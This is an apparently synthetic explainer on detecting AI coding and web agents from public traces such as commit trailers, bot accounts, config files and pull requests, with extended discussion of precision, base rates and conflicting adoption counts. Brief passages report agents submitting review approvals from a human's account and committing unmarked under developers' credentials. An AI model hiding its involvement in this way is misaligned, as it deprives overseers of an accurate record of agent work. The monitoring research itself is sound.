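# Detecting autonomous AI agent activity in public code and web data

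## What agents leave in public, and what a detector must get right

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools, such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser, to complete a task. To fix a bug, for example, an agent opens the files, makes the change, runs the tests and submits the result, whereas a chatbot only describes a fix. Some of this work leaves traces that outsiders can read, mostly in public code repositories (project folders that keep a history of every change) and sometimes elsewhere on the web. Detecting agents from outside means inferring their activity from these traces without help from whoever runs them. The hope is to notice that agents are working autonomously, in large numbers or in new places before anyone announces it.

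Code and the web are sensible places to look for agent activity. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an index of 67 agents, three quarters of which either operated computers for general tasks or helped write software. Kolt's team had to assemble the index by hand, from documentation and letters to developers, because so little about agents was public.

The policy interest is a little older. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues argued that nobody could govern agents without knowing "where, why, how, and by whom" they are used. They assessed three remedies: identifiers attached to agents' outputs, real-time monitoring, and logs for later investigation. Most of the work would fall to the companies that serve agents to users, since they already see all the inputs and outputs. In a plain-language post with the same title, Chan suggested that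 aggregated identifiers could measure how much agents do in each field. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) took up the idea and asked governments to back identifiers that independent researchers could analyse.

Chan and colleagues pointed out a gap in their own proposal. People can run agents on their own hardware or on rented servers, with no company in between to attach an identifier or keep a log. Someone with bad intentions might do so for that reason, and public traces matter most in these cases.

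### An agent at work on a repository

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a coding agent runs. A program sends a language model the task and checks the reply for requests to use a tool, such as "search these files" or "run the tests". It runs the tool, sometimes after asking the user for permission, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply indicates that the task is complete.

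Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a public project on GitHub, the most common site for sharing code. The agent searches the code and reads any instruction files the project keeps for agents, typically named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. It edits the code, runs the tests, and edits again when they fail. All of this happens on the developer's machine or a rented server, so the public can't see it. The first public trace is the commit, a recorded change with an author, a time and a message (often written by the agent), which becomes visible once somebody uploads it. The agent may then open a pull request, a proposal to merge its commits into the project. This adds a description, a branch name, perhaps a label, and any discussion between the reviewers and the agent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts its branch names with its own name.

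Outsiders see what an agent produced but rarely the instruction that started the work. An exception is when a developer assigns a written issue to an agent, because the issue is the instruction. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sorts the code traces into four kinds: bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags on author names, and configuration files.

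Configuration and instruction files for coding agents are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) includes instruction files from 5,998 of the 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories it covers, or about a quarter, as of October 2026. But such a file proves only that somebody prepared for an agent. Of the 4,738 repositories with these files in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), 3,392 also had commits that credited an AI tool. Agents may have worked on the other 28% without being credited, or not at all.

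The fuller record, with prompts, tool calls and approvals, usually exists outside the public data. Codex puts a link to its run log in the pull request, but Robbes and colleagues found that opening the log requires a login on OpenAI's servers.

### An agent at work on a website

Web agents run the same loop, with a browser as the tool. They "type, click, and scroll", in Kolt's words. The browser requests a page, the model receives the page's text or a picture of it and picks the next action, and the browser carries out that action. Each request adds a line to the web server's log with the time, the network address it came from, the page requested, and a short string in which the visiting software identifies itself, truthfully or not. Scripts on the page can also record pointer movements and typing speed. Some agents sign their requests cryptographically, which lets a site check the sender.

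Only the site's owner and the companies that relay its traffic can read any of this, and even they see only part of an agent's activity. As Chan and colleagues note, a service can observe only the actions that reach it, while the company running the agent can in principle see them all. A shop's owner may have a minute-by-minute record of one visit and not know that the same agent visited a hundred other shops that afternoon.

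Wikis are the main exception, since they publish every edit. Outsiders found agents belonging to OpenAI on a German wiki. Scan archives are another exception. They come from services that open a web address on request, usually to check it for malicious content, and many of these services publish what they find.

| Record | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit metadata | Author, time, message, credit lines | Anyone, if the repository is public |
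| Pull requests and issues | Branch name, labels, description, discussion | Anyone, if the repository is public |
| Configuration and instruction files | Permissions, conventions, guidance for agents | Anyone, if the developer uploads them to a public repository |
| Agent run logs | Prompts, tool calls, approvals | Usually the user and the company serving the agent |
| Web server logs | Network address, time, pages, software string | The site's owner and companies relaying its traffic |
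| Public edit histories | Account or address, time, text changed | Anyone |
| Scan archives | Address scanned, time, what the page loaded | Anyone, for scans the service publishes |

The table is weighted heavily towards code because outsiders can study millions of commits without asking permission. For most of the web, they have to rely on what site owners and network companies choose to release.

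### Agent, autonomy, operator

Detecting autonomous agents involves three questions that discussions of the topic tend to conflate. The first is whether something is an AI agent. The second is whether it is acting autonomously, that is, choosing and carrying out actions without a person directing or approving each one. The third is who operates it, meaning who runs it and can stop it. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

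A commit can show that an agent took part without showing whether it acted autonomously. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a co-author trailer by default, which is a line at the end of the commit message that credits a second author. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, the line names the model in use at that moment, and users can reword it or switch it off. Suppose one developer reads every change Claude Code proposes, rejects half, rewrites some of the rest by hand and then tells it to commit, while another types one sentence and leaves the agent to work unsupervised. Both commits can list the developer as author and carry the same trailer.

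Checking commits by hand doesn't show how autonomously an agent worked. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 correctly detected commits with agent signatures and classed 139 as the agent's own work and 7 as human work with an agent credited. They still advise treating the whole group as "agent-touched" rather than fully autonomous. Their samples paired each commit with its message and its project's address, neither of which shows how closely a person was watching.

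A few other traces give weak evidence of autonomy. Some configuration files list which actions an agent may take without asking, and Robbes and colleagues suggest using them to compare tightly supervised projects with loosely supervised ones. That seems worth doing, though a permission doesn't show what the agent actually did. GitHub's own Copilot cloud agent leaves more evidence. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a layout that reverses Claude Code's, with the agent as the author and the person who gave it the task as the co-author. The commit message also links to a log of the session. A reader can tell from the commit that an agent did the work and who assigned it, but has to check the log to see how much that person steered the agent along the way.

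It can be unclear who operates a hosted agent, because both the customer who sets its task and the company whose servers run it can stop it. A commit trailer that names a model identifies the product but doesn't show whether the person behind the account was acting alone, for an employer or under an invented name.

A written record can be wrong about even the simplest of the questions. In March 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, gained a setting that credits Copilot as co-author when AI-generated code is involved. The setting was off by default until April, according to It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*. After the default changed, developers found the credit on commits they had written without Copilot, in some cases with its chat features turned off. Microsoft restored the old default in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable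 in a professional development workflow*. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards, has a public issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, which was opened solely to remove the credit from a single commit. Where nobody has removed a false credit, a detector that trusts it will count a human as an agent.

### Four numbers

Any detector will flag some human activity and miss some agent activity. Four quantities describe these errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are agent activity. *Recall* is the share of all agent activity that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human activity that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all activity that comes from agents.

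Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are agents, while the false-positive rate is the share of human accounts that are flagged. People easily confuse them because both concern false alarms, but when agents are rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts (0.1%) are agents and the rest are humans. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 950 agents and 9,990 humans. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts would be agents, a precision of 8.7%.

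With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general rule is:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

At a base rate of 10%, the same detector reaches a precision of 91%. Early warning is harder because the base rate is low at the early stage. To get 90% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one human in 9,500.

An easier fix is to run a second test on only the flagged accounts. If the second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 900 agents and 100 humans remain, and precision returns to 90%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because both detectors may well mistake a person who runs scripts at regular hours and writes terse, uniform messages for an agent.

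The four numbers also differ in how easy they are to measure. Researchers can measure precision by checking a sample of flagged items. Khosravani and Mockus did this with 495 hand labels. Among commits flagged by an exact match to a known bot account, all 92 sampled from each of two data snapshots were correct. Measuring recall would require knowing how much agent activity went unflagged, and they state that their recall is unknown. Measuring the false-positive rate requires a body of work that is certainly human. Commits from before coding agents existed would work, as long as people still write commits the way they did then.

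### What early warning asks of a data stream

A detector should warn of significant autonomous deployment that nobody has announced. To be useful, a data stream must change before that happens, someone must read it in time, and it must raise few enough false alarms that the reader keeps acting on its alerts. Checking the 10,940 flags in the example at ten minutes each would take one person a full working year.

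A stream can be too unreliable for judging single accounts but still good enough to estimate the overall share of agents. The share of accounts flagged, q, equals rb + f(1 − b), so b = (q − f)/(r − f). In the example q is 1.094%, and the formula returns the true base rate of 0.1%. This works only if the analyst knows f almost exactly. If the false-positive rate drifts from 1% to 1.1% and the analyst doesn't notice, the estimate comes out at about 0.2%, and agents appear to have doubled when their share hasn't changed. A new default setting in a popular code editor could cause that drift within weeks.

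Agent activity can also go unrecognised for a long time, even when the evidence is public from the first day. Detection lag is the time between the start of an activity and the point when someone outside the operator recognises it as an agent's. Chan warned that some harmful behaviour may be recognisable only long after it occurs, and that delay in acting on the information could be harmful. A commit appears only after the work it records is done. An instruction file can appear before the work starts, so it is a weaker sign of activity but may be an earlier one.

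Collecting the data also takes time, so the newest data, which an early warning would depend on, may be incomplete. Khosravani and Mockus used periodic snapshots of World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million repositories. Their latest snapshot ran to April 2026, and their paper came out in June. Commits by both humans and agents fell by about half in April, which they attributed to incomplete collection that month, so they ended their trend line in March.

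## Finding agent traces in version-control records

Some coding agents sign their commits, while others leave only a settings file or no trace at all. Khosravani and Mockus counted these traces in three World of Code snapshots, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, which cover GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller sites. They wanted to know how common coding agents were in open-source projects and how much the estimate depended on which trace they counted. For Claude Code, the choice of trace changed the count by a factor of thirty.

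### Four kinds of trace

The simplest trace is a bot account that belongs only to the agent. A researcher who knows the account's email address can look it up directly. OpenHands, an open-source agent, commits from such an account, which had 7,972 commits in the December 2024 snapshot.

Other agents leave a signature in the commit message. Khosravani and Mockus searched for these signatures with regular expressions, which describe text patterns. Replit, an online programming service, automatically commits generated code with a standard message. The phrase "Generated by Replit" matched 385,668 commits in the same snapshot.

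Aider, another agent, adds a suffix to the author's name, so Ana Silva would appear as "Ana Silva (aider)". There is no single account to look up, so the researchers scanned the whole list of authors for the suffix and found 355 developers with 25,215 commits. They had to scan the names as originally written because World of Code normally merges variant spellings of a person's name into one identity, which would have changed "Ana Silva (aider)" to "Ana Silva".

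The last kind of trace is a configuration file in a project whose commits show almost no sign of the agent. Khosravani and Mockus searched for file paths ending in a known name, such as copilot-instructions.md. In December 2024 they found GitHub Copilot's files in 92,276 projects, but its traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. They call such agents "silent". Aider was the reverse, with configuration files in only four projects in the whole archive.

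One product can leave several kinds of trace, and the mix changes over time. By October 2025, Copilot had a cloud agent with its own account, which had made 1,127,201 commits, more than any other agent in the snapshot.

Two precautions make the counts more trustworthy. Forks are copies of a repository that include its history, so Khosravani and Mockus removed them to avoid counting the same commits more than once. They also tested their author lookup on the December 2024 snapshot, which predates Claude Code and Codex, and found no commits from either. To check that the lookup was working, they searched for Dependabot, an older bot that updates software dependencies, and found 471,794 commits.

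### The thirtyfold gap

In the October 2025 snapshot, 28,154 commits had Anthropic's no-reply address as their author. Khosravani and Mockus then searched the commit messages for two signatures: a co-author trailer crediting Claude at that address, and a line marking the commit as generated by Claude Code. They report that this added 821,824 commits and brought the total to 850,157. Searching by author address alone had therefore found only 3.3% of the total.

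The sum of 28,154 and 821,824 is 849,978, which is 179 commits, or about 0.02%, short of the stated total. The 821,824 must be the additional commits found by the message search, as the paper says, because subtracting the 21,971 commits that both searches found would lower the sum to 828,007, much further from the stated total. With or without the missing 179, the total is about thirty times the number found by the account search.

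The result was similar in the April 2026 snapshot, where searching for the bot account found 4.0% of 886,122 Claude Code commits. Most Claude Code users commit under their own names and credit Claude in the commit message's trailer, so a search for agent accounts misses nearly all of these commits.

### Commits with no trace at all

With two searches and a known overlap, it is tempting to estimate how many commits both searches missed. Ecologists do this with animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many of the second batch have marks. If the first catch has n₁ fish, the second n₂, and m fish are in both, the estimated population is:

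N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

For Claude Code, n₁ is 28,154, m is 21,971, and n₂ is 843,795 (the additional message matches plus the overlap). The formula gives about 1.08 million commits, which would mean the two searches missed about 230,000.

That estimate is not valid here, because the formula assumes that either search could have found any of the commits and that being found by one doesn't change the odds of being found by the other. If a developer switches off the trailer and commits under their own name, neither search can find those commits, and the three numbers in the formula stay the same however many there are. The overlap shows only that 78% of the commits from Claude's own account also had a signature in the message, and people who let an agent use its own account are probably not the people who hide it. Khosravani and Mockus therefore treat their total as a lower bound.

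Measuring the share of agent activity that has no marker requires records from inside a project. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, used saved transcripts of Claude Code sessions at a London startup where Manji was technical lead. Of 786 pull requests merged there between July and October 2026, Manji linked 657 to agents, and only 229 of those (35%) had an explicit marker. The other 428 were opened from Manji's own user account. Manji inferred that agents had opened them, and the transcripts showed an agent session doing so for 330 of the 342 that could be checked. Whether a pull request had a marker depended on the workflow, because only some sessions added trailers.

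The true share at the startup may be below 35%, because the other engineers also used agents and 66 of their pull requests had no marker. But one team of three engineers using a single agent is too little evidence to scale up the census by its figure. The case does show that a team can work with agents every day and leave most of that work unmarked without trying to hide anything.

Unmarked work may also be concentrated at the start of a project. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that used agents to write a computer-checkable version of a mathematical proof. Of its 2,778 commits, 788 (28.4%) are explicitly marked as agent work, 464 by agent-named accounts and 324 by agent trailers. At first, agents ran on developers' own machines, used the developers' credentials and committed without trailers. The team set up bot accounts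 and trailers later, so anyone relying on these markers would have noticed the agents late.

### How often a match is wrong

To test precision, Khosravani and Mockus randomly sampled matches for each combination of trace, snapshot and agent, and labelled each match true, false or uncertain. They report 495 labels, but the sample sizes they list add up to 485. The table gives the precision for each kind of trace, with the 95% confidence interval and the number of labels in brackets.

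| Trace | October 2025 snapshot | April 2026 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% (96.0–100; 92) | 100% (96.0–100; 92) |
| Message signature | 75.0% (64.5–83.2; 80) | 90.5% (83.0–94.9; 95) |
| Altered author name | 78.9% (63.7–88.9; 38) | 86.8% (72.7–94.2; 38) |
| Configuration file | Not tested | 92.0% (81.2–96.8; 50) |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. When all n labels are correct, the lower end is n / (n + 1.96²). For 92 labels that is 96.0%, so a few matches in every hundred could be wrong even when all 92 labels are correct.

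Searching by author name can produce false matches because some people are called Claude. In one small test of the author name "Claude", all eight commits sampled from the October 2025 snapshot were false matches, as were four of the eight sampled from April 2026.

Message signatures seem to have become more reliable between the two snapshots, but much of the change comes from Replit, whose search pattern the researchers had fixed in the meantime. Without Replit, precision rises from 77.6% to 86.2%, and the intervals for these two figures overlap.

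These figures pool several agents and use similar numbers of labels for agents of very different sizes, so they don't measure the precision of the Claude Code count. They still allow a pessimistic estimate. If only 77.6% of Claude Code's additional message matches were real, the total would drop to about 666,000 and the gap would be 24-fold. The true precision is probably higher, since few people would type Anthropic's no-reply address into a commit message by accident.

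The 92% for configuration files measures only whether a file really was an agent's configuration file, not whether anyone had used the agent. To check for use in the April 2026 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus looked for Claude commits in all 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file and found some in 13,407 (63.6%). They call this a lower bound on active use, because people can work with Claude Code without leaving a mark in their commits. Robbes and colleagues had the same problem across agents in general, since more than 40% of the projects where they found some marker of agent use had none in the commits.

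Configuration files can be missing from projects that use agents. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 20% of projects with such files exclude all of them from the shared Git history. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can also keep their settings in a personal folder that applies to every project, in which case there is no settings file to upload.

### Agent commits and human commits with a trailer

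Of the 146 correct message matches, 7 (4.8%) were human commits with an agent trailer. The other 139 weren't necessarily autonomous, because Khosravani and Mockus counted any commit that the agent "authored or auto-formatted" in full, which can include work that a person directed closely.

The 4.8% figure is also uncertain. It is based on 7 cases in 146, for which the Wilson interval is about 2% to 10%, and the sample mixes several agents. Khosravani and Mockus did not measure the share across the 850,157 Claude Code commits and say it may differ.

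Some researchers classify agent activity by product. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, treated Devin, a commercial coding agent, as fully autonomous, and grouped Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex as agents that developers supervise to varying degrees. This is a reasonable way to compare groups of code, but it reflects how people typically use a product, so it can't show whether somebody was directing a particular run.

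Agents can submit approvals through a human's account, so review records don't reliably show whether a person checked the work. At Manji's startup, an agent session submitted each of the 86 pull request approvals made from Manji's account between 28 September and 16 October. Manji had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which.

### Commits and pull requests show different agents

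Researchers can also count agent activity by pull requests, using AIDev, a public dataset that covers Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, built the first version by searching GitHub. They identified Codex, Copilot and Cursor by the start of the branch name, Devin by its bot account, and Claude Code by the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the pull request. This gave them 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe a version that extends coverage by 40 days, to 1 August 2025, and has roughly twice as many pull requests, with 932,791 from 116,211 repositories.

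Khosravani and Mockus set the larger version beside their own count from the October 2025 snapshot:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex has by far the most pull requests of any agent and Claude Code the fewest, but Claude Code ranks second by commits and Codex has very few. A pull request can contain many commits, and the census covers a later period, but neither difference could produce so large a reversal.

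Khosravani and Mockus cite squash merging as a reason agent traces can be missing from a project's main history. When a project accepts a pull request in the ordinary way, all of its commits join the main history with their authors and messages. A squash merge combines them into one new commit, which can lose the agent traces in the originals. This can affect Codex, which usually delivers its work through pull requests, while Claude Code typically commits directly.

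A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one commit with one date, even if several people worked on it for weeks. The practice is widespread. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, looked at 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits and found at least one squash merge in 39% of them, up from 18% in 2016. In eight large projects that squash at least some of their pull requests, between 35% and 65% of merged pull requests had contained more than one commit.

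But squash merging probably isn't the whole explanation for Codex. Khosravani and Mockus found Codex commits in 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev has Codex pull requests, or 0.04%. If squash merging were the only cause, they should have found Codex commits in many more, because some repositories never squash. The comparison with Bock and colleagues' 39% is rough, since that figure is for larger projects and misses squash merges with customised titles, but the difference is very large.

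A simpler cause is that most Codex commits never had a mark. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, a researcher reported finding no attribution on Codex commits, unlike those of Claude, Devin and Copilot. When Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025, they found about 2.1 million matches for Codex branch names but 305 commits crediting a Codex address.

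Codex has since gained a co-author trailer, whose standard text includes the name Codex and an OpenAI address. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, described the trailer as a default in late March 2026, but according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, it works only when the user has enabled a particular feature. Khosravani and Mockus searched for "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli", neither of which appears in the trailer. Their count of 731 Codex commits in the April 2026 snapshot could therefore omit the commits that have it.

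The count of zero for Cursor also depends on the search method, and it is plainly wrong. Khosravani and Mockus searched for a name suffix, found nothing and concluded that Cursor doesn't use one. In the same month as the snapshot, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 40,700 commits crediting the address of Cursor's agent, though GitHub's search counts are rough.

Claude Code's share of the pull requests is small partly because, according to Robbes and colleagues, its workflow didn't include pull requests until 29 September 2025, nearly two months after AIDev's cut-off. If Claude Code users opened a pull request themselves, AIDev would include it only if its text contained the words that Li and colleagues searched for.

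Comparing repositories over the same months gives a fairer picture of what each method misses. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, 79% of which were absent from AIDev's list of 1,915. This implies that about 1,500 repositories were on both lists and that the commit search missed roughly 400, or about a fifth, of those on AIDev's list, a rare outside check on the commit search. Neither method finds repositories with no trace of either kind.

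The choice of record also affects what kind of work agents seem to do. Khosravani and Mockus used the same rules to classify Devin's commits and pull requests. New features made up 45% of the pull requests they could classify but 21% of the commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. They didn't match the two samples by repository, so differences between the projects may explain some of the gap. Still, anyone looking for a change in agents' work over time would first have to make sure that the mix of commits and pull requests had stayed the same.

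### The rise in early 2026

Khosravani and Mockus report that agents' share of commits, excluding those by conventional bots, grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. This trend is the closest their census comes to an early-warning signal. It covers 315,426 projects, each of which had at least one detected agent commit between December and April.

This restriction makes the share larger than it would be across all public code. The numerator includes every agent commit the researchers detected, because one is enough to include a project, but the denominator omits human commits in projects where they detected no agents. The paper doesn't report how much counting those commits would lower each month's percentage.

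The growth estimate is more reliable than the estimate of the share itself. If commits outside the group grew at about the same rate as those inside it, the share among all commits would also have risen about fourfold. Both ends of the trend come from one snapshot, so the archive's expansion between snapshots can't explain the growth. Better labelling might explain part of it, because the measured share rises when a tool starts signing its commits or a developer stops removing the signature, even without any new agent activity.

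Comparisons between snapshots are much less reliable. The paper lists a 4% rise in Claude Code's commits from the October 2025 snapshot to the April 2026 one, and a 54% fall in Devin's. But the later snapshot covers five months, while the earlier total spans about eight months for Claude Code and nearly a year for Devin. Claude Code's average monthly commits rose from roughly 106,000 to 177,000, and Devin's barely changed. Khosravani and Mockus warn against reading these percentages as rates of adoption.

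Claude Code accounts for half of the 1,772,677 agent commits listed for the later snapshot. The list covers eight agents but omits Copilot's cloud agent, the largest in October 2025, so half is not necessarily Claude Code's share of all agent commits.

### Search patterns expire

All of these counts depend on patterns written at a particular time, and agent developers keep changing their products. Robbes and colleagues warn that such patterns go out of date. Cursor, for example, moved its rules from a single file, .cursorrules, to a folder, .cursor. AGENTS.md began as the guidance file for Codex, and then other agents adopted it. A repository with an AGENTS.md file now probably uses some coding agent, but the file no longer identifies which one.

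Both changes affect the census. Khosravani and Mockus list .cursorrules as the file for Cursor, and their count barely rises, from 28,909 in December 2024 to 29,689 in April 2026. Between those dates, Robbes and colleagues found about 98,300 matches on GitHub for the new folder and 16,600 for the old file. The count for Cursor may therefore have stayed flat because the old file name was falling out of use. The census also assigns 134,810 versions of AGENTS.md to Codex, some of which must come from users of other agents.

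The paper first gives 92,276 as the number of projects with Copilot's configuration file in December 2024, then uses the same figure as a number of file versions and compares it with 211,166 versions in April 2026. Since a project can contain many versions of a file, part of the apparent increase could come from the change of unit.

The most dramatic drop was for Replit, where a phrase that had matched 385,668 commits in the December 2024 snapshot matched four in the October 2025 one. When Khosravani and Mockus added a second phrase, from a trailer that Replit puts on its commits, the count rose to 312,705. They attribute the drop to an incomplete pattern, but that does not easily explain why the same phrase had worked so well before. An analyst who relied on the first phrase alone would have concluded that one of the most active agents in open source had almost stopped making commits.

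A sudden drop like that is at least suspicious. It is harder to notice when a pattern has never matched a new agent, and by October 2025 there were about three dozen agents to track. In response, Robbes and colleagues started a shared list of patterns, with the period in which each is valid, and asked other researchers to help maintain it. They expect common standards such as AGENTS.md to make it easier to detect that an agent was used but harder to tell which one.

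## Why counts of agent-written code disagree

Estimates published in 2026 of how common agents are in public code range from under 1% to about 76%. All cover GitHub and rely on traces like those in Khosravani and Mockus's census. They differ mostly because they are percentages of different things.

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) counts established projects with any trace of an agent. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), by the same group, repeats the count for newly created projects. Nesbitt (2026) counted commits that credited an AI tool in the repositories behind the most widely used software packages. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, is a smaller count of the same kind. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), part of an index that tracks coding agents, gives a share of pull requests.

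| Source | Unit | Sample | Date | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbes and colleagues | Project | 128,018 established projects | 21 February 2026 | Files, commits, pull requests | 22.20–28.66% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Project | 12,794 projects created after August 2025 | Early April 2026 | Files, commits, pull requests | 71.83–76.15% |
| Nesbitt | Commit | 5,682 critical repositories | Year to 29 July 2026 | Four kinds of credit in commits | 2.93% |
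| RedMonk | Commit | Fifteen widely used projects | First half of 2026 | Two kinds of credit in commits | Under 1% |
| Amplifying | Pull request | Most recent public pull requests | To 27 September 2026 | Any public mark | 32.5% |

### The range for established projects

Robbes and colleagues started from GitHub projects with at least ten stars (bookmarks). They left out forks and any project with fewer than 5,000 lines of code, fewer than 100 commits or no commit in the previous three months. These filters reduced hundreds of millions of projects to about 130,000. They then searched files, commits and pull requests for 196 patterns covering 63 agents. They also read each project's .gitignore, which lists files to keep out of the shared history, because a project that lists CLAUDE.md there probably has one on somebody's machine.

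The low estimate is 28,418 projects, or 22.20%. Of these, 15,467 had agent files or listed them in .gitignore, and the other 12,951 had neither but did have commits linked to an agent.

The high estimate adds projects that both searches missed. Of the 15,467 projects with agent files, the commit search had found only 9,440, or 61.03%. Robbes and colleagues assumed that it worked equally well on projects without agent files, so that the 12,951 it found there were 61.03% of the true number:

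12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

Adding the 15,467 gives 36,687 projects, or 28.66%.

This calculation is equivalent to the fish-counting formula, which gives the same 36,687 when the first catch is the 15,467 projects with agent files, the second is the 22,391 with agent commits, and 9,440 are in both. As with Claude Code's commits, developers who hide one trace may also hide the other, so the true figure could be above the "high" estimate. But some of the 6,027 projects with agent files and no agent commits may have stopped using agents or never used them, which would make the estimate too high.

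Robbes and colleagues think they are more likely to have undercounted than overcounted. Of the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in their share of agent commits, half added or edited agent files after the drop. This suggests that those projects were still using agents, since people rarely maintain instructions for a tool they have abandoned.

The low estimate could still be slightly too high, because one false match is enough to count a project. In hand checks, only 8 of 397 commits and 1 of 398 pull requests were clearly false matches. But Robbes and colleagues drew these samples from projects that had both agent files and agent commits, where a match is most likely to be real. The checks are weaker evidence about the 12,951 projects that had agent commits but no agent files.

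### Changing one thing at a time

Nesbitt also scanned RedMonk's fifteen projects, so comparing the two scans can separate some of the causes of the disagreement. RedMonk looked for commits with an agent as author or an AI tool as co-author. Nesbitt looked for those too, along with "Assisted-By" trailers that name an AI tool and tool-specific credit formats.

| Change | Share before | Share after |
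|---|---|---|
| Add Nesbitt's extra signals to RedMonk's projects | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| Replace RedMonk's projects with critical repositories | 1.05% | 4.13% |
| Count active repositories instead of commits, over a full year | 2.93% | 19.4% |
| Also count repositories that only have instruction files | 19.4% | Up to 23% |
| Replace established projects with new ones (Robbes and colleagues) | 26.46% | 71.83% |

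The extra signals nearly doubled the share in RedMonk's projects but raised it only from 3.57% to 4.13% in the critical repositories. They can matter a great deal in a single project, such as go-git, where Nesbitt found a signal in 269 of 731 commits and RedMonk's rules would have found 12.

The choice of projects mattered more. RedMonk picked fifteen important projects of various sizes and favoured those written in C. Two of them supplied about three quarters of the matches, and almost half had none. Nesbitt's set includes many smaller, newer and company-run repositories, but a few owners can still dominate a figure. Among packages on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, 6.84% of commits had a signal. When Nesbitt removed the repositories of Microsoft and related organisations, the share fell to 0.88%.

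Changing the unit from commits to repositories had the largest effect. In Nesbitt's year of data, 17,279 of 589,798 commits (2.93%) had a signal. These commits came from 687 of the 3,533 repositories active that year (19.4%). A repository with one credited commit counts as much as one with a thousand, so the share of repositories is nearly seven times the share of commits. Another 125 repositories had instruction files but no credited commits. If all of them were active that year, 23% of active repositories would have some trace of agents.

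That is close to Robbes and colleagues' low estimate for February, but they had raised it to 31.63% by the end of May. Their longer period, larger set of patterns and different projects could all contribute to the remaining gap. Their own data also show that the result depends on the unit counted. In projects with both agent files and agent commits, about 456,000 of the 9.9 million commits by people or agents (4.6%) were AI-assisted. Counting lines would give a different percentage again, because the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit added 11.

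The difference between established and new projects is the hardest to interpret. In early April 2026, Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in at least 71.83% of new projects, against 26.46% of older ones. They required at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code in both groups, and they warn that this could bias the sample of new projects towards those that use agents. A ten-year-old project easily meets that minimum, but a project a few months old may have grown that large because agents wrote much of it. Many of the new projects were also tools for building or running agents, and one developer had created more of the repositories with agent traces than Microsoft had.

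Still, agents could be even more common in the new projects than the count shows. The median commit that Robbes and colleagues classed as human added 29 lines in new projects and 10 in older ones. They consider such a large rise in human output implausible and suspect that some of these commits were made with agents but not marked as such. But young projects may naturally have larger commits, so it would be fairer to compare them with projects that were the same age before coding agents existed.

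### A third of pull requests

Amplifying's 32.5% comes from samples taken up to 27 September 2026, and its later figures are much lower. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives 21% in the November edition, with samples up to 31 October, and 17.8% in the December edition, with samples up to 29 November. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives a share of 17.4% for June.

Amplifying's *Methodology* describes each sample as the 1,000 most recent public pull requests on GitHub, which cover only about a minute of activity. In late November, Claude Code marked about 1.9 million pull requests a week, which Amplifying puts at roughly 17.5% of the total, implying that people and agents together opened about 1,000 a minute. The December figure combines two samples, so it covers around two minutes. The usual margin of error for a sample of this size is 1.7 percentage points either way,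 but that assumes the pull requests are independent, and one script can open hundreds in a row.

Amplifying also divides the marked pull requests in 32 programming languages by all pull requests in those languages, which gave 30.1% for all of October. A month is a better basis than a few minutes, but the method relies on search counts that Amplifying says can vary by 30% to 40% between runs when they reach the millions. A 30% swing could lower the 30.1% to 21%.

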